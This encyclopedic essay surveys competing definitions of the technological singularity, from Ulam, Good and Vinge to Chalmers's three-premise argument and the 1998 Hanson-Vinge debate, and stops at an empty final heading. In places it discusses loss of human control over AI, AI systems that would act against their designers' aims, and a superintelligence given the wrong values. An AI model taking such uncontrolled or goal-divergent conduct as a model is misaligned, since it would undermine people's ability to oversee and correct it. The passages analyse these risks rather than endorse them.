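# What Counts as a Technological Singularity: Self-Improvement, Unpredictability and Loss of Control

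## What people have meant by "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), would transform human life faster or more deeply than people could follow. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have discussed versions of this idea since the 1950s without agreeing on a definition. The disagreement became public in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", Elon Musk posted much the same on X, and several prominent researchers replied that it had not arrived. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), a South African news report, the people in the dispute had no common definition. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*,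 complained that the executives making the claim had not defined their terms.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. If x is the time left until some date, 1/x grows past every limit as the date approaches. This is called finite-time blow-up, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation held.

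Exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it is still finite. To become infinite in a finite time, it would have to double faster and faster, with the doubling times shrinking quickly enough. If the doublings take a year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year and so on, the quantity stays finite even though the doublings keep speeding up, because the total time they take grows without limit.

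Hardly anyone expects technology to reach infinity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) regretted that the word "singularity" had led people to assume otherwise and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. He also defended equations that reach infinity at a finite time. Such an equation may fit real growth well for a while, and the point where it reaches infinity roughly marks when it stops applying and something else takes over.

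Physicists often interpret their own singularities similarly. A black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. Under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a typical black hole contains a singularity, where the geometry of space and time breaks down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory's description is failing there, while others hope for new physics. Physicists have no fully satisfactory definition of "singularity" either.

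Writers on technology have often borrowed a different part of the black hole, its event horizon, the boundary that outsiders cannot see past and that a traveller can cross only once. In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this comparison in remarks that The Week reported, saying that someone falling in would notice nothing special at the moment of crossing. The word "singularity" has therefore suggested two rather different images, a curve that gets too steep and a boundary that hides what lies behind it.

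An early use of "singularity" for human history appears in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives the idea one sentence, in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and his worry that a later civilisation might care less for science. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, prints it as something von Neumann said.

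The sentence describes acceleration and a break but does not mention thinking machines. Ulam gives no hint that he meant "essential singularity" in its mathematical sense, though both men knew the term. Near such a point, a function comes as close as one likes to practically any value, which would make a good metaphor for a future that could go anywhere.

The statistician I. J. Good and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought machines into the idea. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of minds greater than ours.

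### Three schools, nine meanings

By 2007, people were using "singularity" in such different ways that it irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with his own position in the debate. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he sorted the uses into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

The accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further advances. In this view, people underestimate future change because they intuitively expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own lives. The strong version of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

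The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky identified with Vinge, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will be different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence, whether through AI or through devices connected to the brain. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because a person would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as they would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

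Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so if technology can produce greater intelligence, each gain helps with the next. The strong version of the claim is that this works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out, but if it is 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than a hundred times the size of the first. Yudkowsky expected such a process to quickly produce minds far beyond ours before it reached physical limits.

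He thought that the three core claims support one another. If technology speeds itself up, it should reach the improvement of minds sooner. Better minds would speed it up further, and a world shaped by them would probably look strange to us. The strong versions of the claims, however, tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, to 2099, but AI overtakes people well before then. On the strong event horizon claim, the forecast is worthless, because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds greater than any human one. On the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is far too low, because designers that think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a pace set by human engineers. These two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the claim that intelligence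 will rise rapidly to the physical limits is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the event horizon.

Some of the history in the essay is doubtful. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word and so calls the event horizon its original meaning, but Ulam used the word decades earlier, in a sentence that begins with acceleration. Danaylov would also put Vinge in two schools. Neither point affects the argument about 2099, which depends only on what the claims are.

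Sandberg found the same three clusters in the literature, but his full list is longer.

| Meaning in Sandberg's survey | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
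| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future from what they now know |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial minds succeed humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis comes |
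| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time |

Some of these meanings imply others. More often, Sandberg warned, writers conflate things that would probably happen together but need not. In his example, superintelligence emerges without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a low start. Observers notice little for a long time because they are poor at telling one level of sub-human ability from another. Machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising at the same rate, which feels like a sudden leap.

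He noted other ambiguities that apply across the table. A singularity might happen to one small group or to the whole economy, over hours or centuries, and people disagree on whether to focus on the event itself or the long trend behind it.

Some people who took the idea seriously grew wary of the word "singularity". Muehlhauser (2012) began a discussion of the intelligence explosion by setting aside claims the public associates with the word, including that Moore's law will continue and that technological trends must be exponential. Company executives and journalists still use the term, but people who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) no longer use it much, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk.

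### Conditions, causes and consequences

Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. He mentioned an old futurist FAQ that defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Giving that moment a name doesn't explain why it would be interesting or what follows from it.

It helps here to distinguish a defining condition from a cause and a consequence. The defining condition of a flood, for example, is that water covers land that is normally dry. Heavy rain is a common cause and ruined carpets are a common consequence, but neither is part of the definition. A burst dam can flood a valley without rain, and a flood in an empty field doesn't ruin any carpets.

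Some words do have a cause or a consequence built into their meaning, though. A sunburn must come from the sun, so the same red skin from a hot stove is a different injury. A fatal accident must kill someone. Similarly, even if loss of control would be a consequence of self-improving AI, it might still be part of the definition of "singularity". We can test whether a feature is part of the definition by imagining it missing and asking whether the word would still apply.

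Suppose machines redesign themselves and surpass every human mind within a month, yet people predict the results quite well. One person concludes that there was no singularity. Another concludes that there was one, and that people were wrong to expect it to make prediction impossible. No observation could settle this disagreement, since the two agree about every event. Observation can show whether a singularity occurred only if someone first states what condition counts as one.

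Four ideas recur in definitions of the singularity: recursive self-improvement, runaway speed, unpredictability and loss of control. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman included all four when he told TechCentral that the term often refers to a point at which AI systems can improve their own capabilities so rapidly that technological progress becomes hard to predict, understand or control. In his definition, the last two follow from the first two. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term using self-improvement, speed and difficulty of control, but not unpredictability.

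Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Harsh Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that people usually treat AGI as a milestone that might come before a singularity, not as the singularity itself. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and it may be fast or slow.

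AI research automation is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that might result. A feedback loop is runaway if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even when outside inputs such as money and researchers do not grow. Such a loop need not reach infinite capability in a finite time, as the sums of doubling times show.

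The prediction limit is the claimed point beyond which people cannot foresee events because minds greater than their own shape them. Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Under human supervision, people set an AI system's aims, can follow what it does and can stop it, each to varying degrees.

Under these definitions, the four candidates need not occur together. AISafety.info points out that a very fast takeoff need not involve recursive self-improvement, because human engineers might improve AI in large jumps, and that recursive self-improvement might begin slowly. Unpredictability and loss of control can also occur separately. Someone playing against a chess program cannot foresee its moves but can switch it off at any time, while people below an avalanche may see where it is going but be unable to stop it.

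## The view that self-improvement is what defines it

Many writers use "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers gave perhaps the most careful defence of this usage in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between these lies what he called the core sense, an explosion of intelligence through machines that design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Even the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls growth through recursive self-improvement perhaps the idea's best-known form.

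### Good's paragraph

The mechanism comes from one paragraph of a long paper by I. J. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, much of which is about how brains and machines might represent meaning. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good had already written that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur".

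In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided they can keep it under control.

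The premise is hard to dispute, largely because of how Good defines an ultraintelligent machine. The definition covers all intellectual activities, so a machine that beat everyone at chess, law and mathematics but could not design machines would not count. The argument is also conditional, since it only concerns what would happen if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

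The inference to "even better machines" doesn't specify what they would be better than. If they were only better than the machines people can design, they might be no better than the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers argues that they would be better than the machine that designed them. Suppose people built the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, the best machine it can design is better than the best they can design. It is itself no better than the best they can design, since they designed it, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, as long as that machine is also a better designer than its maker and not just better at other things.

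Good's definition has a small gap because it compares the machine with any one person, while large teams design computers. A machine could design better than any member of a team but worse than the team as a whole. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but that depends on what the copies cost.

The larger assumption is that the process keeps going. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that repetition is only implicit in what Good wrote. In the summary of his own paper, Good simply states that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. Even if each machine can design a better one, the next design might be much harder than the last. Suppose each generation of machines takes twice as much work to design as the one before, but works only one and a half times as fast. Each round then takes a third longer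 than the one before, and the tenth takes about thirteen times as long as the first. The machines keep getting better, but this is not an explosion, because each improvement takes longer than the last. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore makes it an explicit condition that AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to commentators on his 2010 article, includes a parody of Good's argument suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the argument goes, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would expect a teaching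 explosion to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not have pupils who teach 10% better. Anyone who accepts Good's argument and rejects the parody has to explain why designing machines is different from teaching.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers tried to make each of these steps explicit, so that people who reject the conclusion would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

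1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too. In his reply he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argue that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck.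 Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose in their own case, however rare that is.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond some point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising, because if a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, people can probably improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. So human engineers may well be able to reach AI+ just by continuing with a method that already works.

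The third premise contains the recursion. Chalmers imagines a series of systems in which each creates the next, and each is more intelligent than its creator by at least some fixed amount. A long enough series ends in AI++. To show that the series will continue, he relies on a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

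Suppose AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, on some reasonable scale, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. Starting from the human level, the series passes the target in the forty-ninth generation. Now suppose the gains shrink, as in an example Chalmers gives, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but however long the series continues, it never gets more than about 21% above the human level, far short of AI++.

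Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system, over enough generations to reach AI++. His positive evidence for it is weaker. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to give us the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that small differences between designers can matter enormously, but it compares two people at the same stage of a technology, whereas the thesis concerns what happens as the problems get harder. Chalmers does not claim to have settled the matter. His article drew 26 commentaries, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

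All of this assumes that we can compare the intelligence of very different systems. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't rely on a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can create systems that are even better at programming. It also needs a link between that ability and the others we care about. Otherwise, an explosion in programming ability might do little for science or diplomacy.

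### Speed and defeaters

Only the phrases "before long" and "soon after" in the three premises concern speed. Chalmers reads them broadly, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His detailed argument for the third premise leaves out time. To account for it, he adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains, so later steps should take less time than the first.

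The argument can therefore succeed without a fast explosion. If the forty-nine generations in the example take a year each, the series reaches AI++ in about half a century. If they take twenty years each, it gets there in nearly a thousand years. Intelligence doubles at a steady rate in both cases, about once every seven generations, so the process does not run away. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers help design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. A machine that thinks the same thoughts a thousand times faster is not more intelligent by his definition, although he concedes that enough speed could have much the same effect.

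It is less clear whether the thousand-year series would be a singularity. The 2010 "core sense" mentions Good's mechanism but sets no timetable. In the reply, Chalmers defines a singularity as a "rapid increase" in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. A thousand years hardly seems rapid, but he never says exactly how fast the increase must be.

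Defeaters can stop the series at any point. A defeater prevents anyone from using the ability to create more intelligent systems but leaves the ability itself in place. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be almost a tautology. If increases in intelligence stop producing better designers, the proportionality thesis is false and the argument is wrong, so this is not a defeater. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it reluctant or because it concluded that a successor would not be in its interests.

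Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he doubted that prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff mostly agreed that the United States would not try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. A single AI+ with a strong motivation to create greater AI+ might also be enough to continue the series, if it came first and no other AI+ was around to restrain it.

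### Mechanism and definition

Chalmers could have reserved the word "singularity" for AI++ itself, however it comes about. One reason to include self-improvement in the definition is that it explains why progress should continue after machines reach the human level. A definition that mentions only very intelligent machines gives no reason to expect them. On Good's account, each advance also makes the designer of the next one more capable. Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

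In this account, recursive self-improvement matters more than reaching human-level intelligence. Chalmers allows that a system well below human intelligence could in principle start the series of improvements if it could improve itself, and that people could do the same by using their enhanced brains to find further enhancements.

Existing systems can also be checked against a definition based on self-improvement. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) does this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, which equates the singularity with a runaway intelligence explosion caused by AI improving its own design. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning framework that people had fixed in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some of the changes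 can make it better at making later ones. AlphaEvolve finds better algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman concludes that none of these comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

Klainerman reached this verdict in October 2026, after a series of AI results in mathematics that he calls ever more impressive. Those results would count directly towards a singularity under a definition based on ability, but not under his, because a machine may prove theorems brilliantly without improving how anyone builds machines. He checks only three named systems, and he requires a process that keeps going without ongoing human intervention, which is a stricter condition than the one in Good's paragraph. But someone who disagrees with him knows what evidence to look for.

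The check is harder to apply because "self-improvement" has more than one meaning. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed framework, and strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They class nearly all current systems as weak and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, they say, depends on outside benchmarks and human-written standards of success. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off, so small examples already exist in his sense.

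Self-improvement therefore cannot be the whole definition, since a loop that fizzles out is not an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) states the missing condition mathematically. It describes a random "Good process", named after I. J. Good, in which an explosion is almost certain if a quantity r is greater than 1 and impossible otherwise. The result is about a model, and "explosion" there means reaching infinity in a finite time, which Chalmers's core sense does not require. It still shows what a precise criterion would look like, though applying it would require measuring r.

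Zhang and colleagues also link the three terms in what they call a chain of causal dependencies. Recursive self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion, which leads to the singularity, the hypothesised end state. This tends to count against putting self-improvement in the definition. If the end state is machine intelligence far beyond ours, we can describe it without mentioning how it came about, and something other than self-improvement might produce it. Self-improvement would then be a cause of the singularity rather than part of its definition.

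The word "singularity" could work like "sunburn", which names a result with a particular cause. Chalmers uses it in roughly this way, and Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon apply it to a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity. Yet Chalmers concludes only that there will be AI++ (AI far beyond human level), whoever or whatever builds it. An intelligence explosion requires machines that improve machines, because without them it would just be a rapid rise in intelligence. Whether a singularity also requires them depends on whether the word names the explosion or its result.

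### A superhuman AI that stops there

On the self-improvement view, building an AI far more intelligent than any person would not be a singularity if human researchers did it without help from earlier AI systems and the AI never improved further or designed a successor. Chalmers makes a similar point about science fiction. He finds that most of the stories under discussion involve greater-than-human intelligence but not a recursive explosion, and he calls this an important topic that "falls short of a full singularity".

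The case can still fit Good's argument that a machine that surpasses us in every intellectual activity ought to be able to design a better one. The system may be superhuman at most things but poor at AI research, in which case it is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. It may be so close to the limits of possible intelligence that it has little left to gain. Or it may be able to design a successor but not do so, because its owners forbid it or it does not want to.

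The verdict seems reasonable when there is a ban, because the researchers have built a system that could start an explosion but has not started one. If they lift the ban ten years later and the system begins a series of ever more intelligent successors, then under the self-improvement view, the singularity begins at that point. That date is sensible because progress no longer depends on human researchers.

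The verdict is much harder to accept if improvement then stops. Two imaginary worlds each contain the same AI++, which exceeds the cleverest human in intelligence as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In one, people designed it over a century. In the other, people built an AI+, and a rapid series of machines led from it to the AI++. Neither AI++ has a successor, and the two histories are identical from the day it is switched on, down to which diseases disappear and which governments fall. The self-improvement view still implies that only the second world has had a singularity.

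A defender can accept this, since we call a stove burn and a sunburn by different names even when they look the same and heal in the same way. The two worlds differed only before the AI++ arrived, when people in the second probably had far less time to prepare. People who care about the singularity because of what it would do to the world afterwards therefore have little reason to give the two histories different names.

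## The view that greater minds and the end of prediction define it

By Vernor Vinge's definition, both of those worlds have had a singularity, because both contain minds greater than ours. Vinge first published the idea in a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Klainerman quotes the piece's central sentence, in which Vinge wrote that once people created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach a kind of singularity. Vinge called the change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole and expected that people would no longer understand the world that followed. Klainerman adds that the proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, but the quotation mentions only greater intelligence and its effect on our understanding.

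Vinge (1993) gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He wrote that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause the coming change. These entities would make progress much faster, and he saw no reason why they would not create still more intelligent entities in even less time. He called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Much as Good had, Vinge treated self-improvement as something that greater minds would probably do once they existed.

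However, the paper is inconsistent about what defines the Singularity. Vinge writes at one point that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and later that the "intellectual runaway" is its essence. A superhuman AI that never improved further would meet the first definition but not the second. Five years later, replying to critics, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He did not mention a runaway in either claim, and he described very rapid change as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. His later statement therefore favours superhumanity as the essence.

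### Four routes to a greater mind

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Connections between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the people superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

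The biological route needs no AI. Suppose researchers discover a treatment that makes children grow up to be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. These people would be greater minds in Vinge's sense, even if they could not find a better treatment. On the self-improvement view, there would be no singularity unless they went on to produce more intelligent successors. Engineers might likewise create greater minds by connecting people to computers with ordinary software that never redesigns anything.

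Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought they would very likely be easier than AI, because human brains already solve the hardest problems, and suggested that the Internet might reach greater-than-human intelligence first. By September 1998 he was less confident in these routes. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of messages from an e-mail debate, he ranked a very fast takeoff based on finely distributed computing as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that no singularity occurs because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems, and put intelligence amplification in a tie for third.

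If a person working with a machine can count as a greater mind, it is harder to say when the first one arrived. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If the person and the workstation count as one mind, superhuman minds have existed for decades. In the e-mail debate, Damien Sullivan made a similar point about companies. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened.

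Vinge had a much larger difference in mind, comparable to that between a chimpanzee and a human. This would exclude the person with the workstation and probably the aircraft company too, since its engineers can explain the parts of the aircraft to one another. But it is unclear how to measure such a difference in a system with very uneven abilities. The Week reports an argument by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Present AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Good avoided this problem by requiring his machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, but anyone who requires less has to specify which abilities count.

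### What a weaker player can predict

Yudkowsky used chess to explain the argument that greater minds would end prediction. A novice who could predict every move a champion would make in any position could play as well as the champion by making those moves. The novice cannot play that well, and so cannot predict every move. By the same reasoning, people could not predict everything that a mind greater than theirs would do.

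This argument is valid, but its conclusion is limited. The novice may still predict some moves, for example when the champion has only one legal move or can capture an undefended queen. The argument also assumes that the predictor works without help. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can often learn its next move by running the copy, without understanding why the move is good.

The novice can also predict who will win. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 above should score about 99%. As the gap grows, the weaker player can predict the result more easily, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

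It therefore matters whether "unpredictable" refers to particular actions, to outcomes or to the pace of change, because someone can predict one of these and not the others. A novice who is certain to lose may not know whether the game will last twenty moves or sixty. Two equal players with four hours on the clock between them know that the game will end within four hours, but not who will win.

Predicting the outcome of a chess game requires knowing what the stronger player wants. If a champion secretly wants to let a nephew win, the nephew will almost certainly win, however weak he is. If we knew that a mind had superhuman abilities but did not know its aims, we could expect it to get much of what it wanted, but we would not know what the world would then look like. So the argument from chess lets people predict the outcome only if they have some idea of the greater mind's aims.

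Vinge expected the singularity to happen faster than any previous technical revolution, and he based this on a pattern in the past. Natural selection can test changes only by trying them out in the world. People can simulate the results in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations even faster should produce another jump in speed. This may be right, but it uses a model of the past to predict what happens after the point where our models are supposed to fail.

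### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians e-mail list. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), collects comments by eight of the participants.

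In his own comment, Hanson objected to Vinge's claims about speed and unknowability. He argued that economists have found little evidence of a simple link between intelligence and the rate of economic growth. If smarter or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper, output rises once but need not grow faster afterwards. For example, an economy that grows by 3% a year might become 10% larger because of cheaper calculation and then keep growing at the same rate.

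Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, have general languages and know a good deal about how minds work, so they may be able to understand much about more capable minds. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp boundary.

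He also thought that competition would limit what could happen. Suppose that one superhuman mind in a thousand devotes itself to copying itself, so that its kind doubles in number every century, while the other kinds double every two centuries. After two thousand years, slightly more than half of all the minds will be of the fast-growing kind. Someone could predict this without understanding any of their thoughts. Two months before the September debate, Hanson had offered a paper with mathematical predictions about superhuman behaviour. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, praised its reasoning but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. The example assumes that there are many separate minds and that the copies keep the habits of the originals. If a single mind controlled everything, no competition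 would favour the fast-growing kind.

Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people had combined under the name "singularity", which he called Verticality (extremely rapid change), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two proved true and the third false, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past each other. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which present actions would help it go well, so nobody would have a reason to try.

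Bostrom thought that the aims of superhuman minds might be knowable. People would create the first ones and could influence their values, so a forecaster might learn a lot by working out what the creators would want. He imagined a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. People could predict that it would make a great many benches, though they could not foresee its engineering. He admitted that it could be hard to tell which arrangement of matter best served a given aim, and that the creators might give the system the wrong values by mistake.

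Vinge conceded to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the claim that people could not understand superhuman minds, although his intuition still supported it. He also found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman creature might have a conscious part not much deeper than a human mind, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He claimed at least that technology and progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from those of the past and be less knowable. He also thought that speculating about superhuman minds could be a matter of life and death if they arrived gradually, a view that would make little sense if nobody could learn anything about them.

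This largely settled the argument about unknowability. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally and moved the dispute to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years of superhuman AI, which would itself appear within decades. When Vinge responded by restating his two basic claims, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle" and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", leaving his opinions about timing out of the concept.

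Hanson was disappointed because he had wanted a specific theory to criticise. But leaving the timing out of a definition is an advantage, because two people can then agree on what a singularity is even if one expects it in ten years and the other in a thousand.

The programmer Hal Finney responded to a version of the goldfish comparison that used insects. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote in the e-mail debate, but their behaviour contains a simple model of the world that often works on humans. Butterflies avoid people because they avoid all large animals, and fleas and cockroaches do very well around us. In the same way, people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. But predictions that work every day can still miss the events that matter most. A colony of ants may live successfully beside a road for years with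 no way of anticipating the roadworks that will destroy it.

### Unpredictability as a definition

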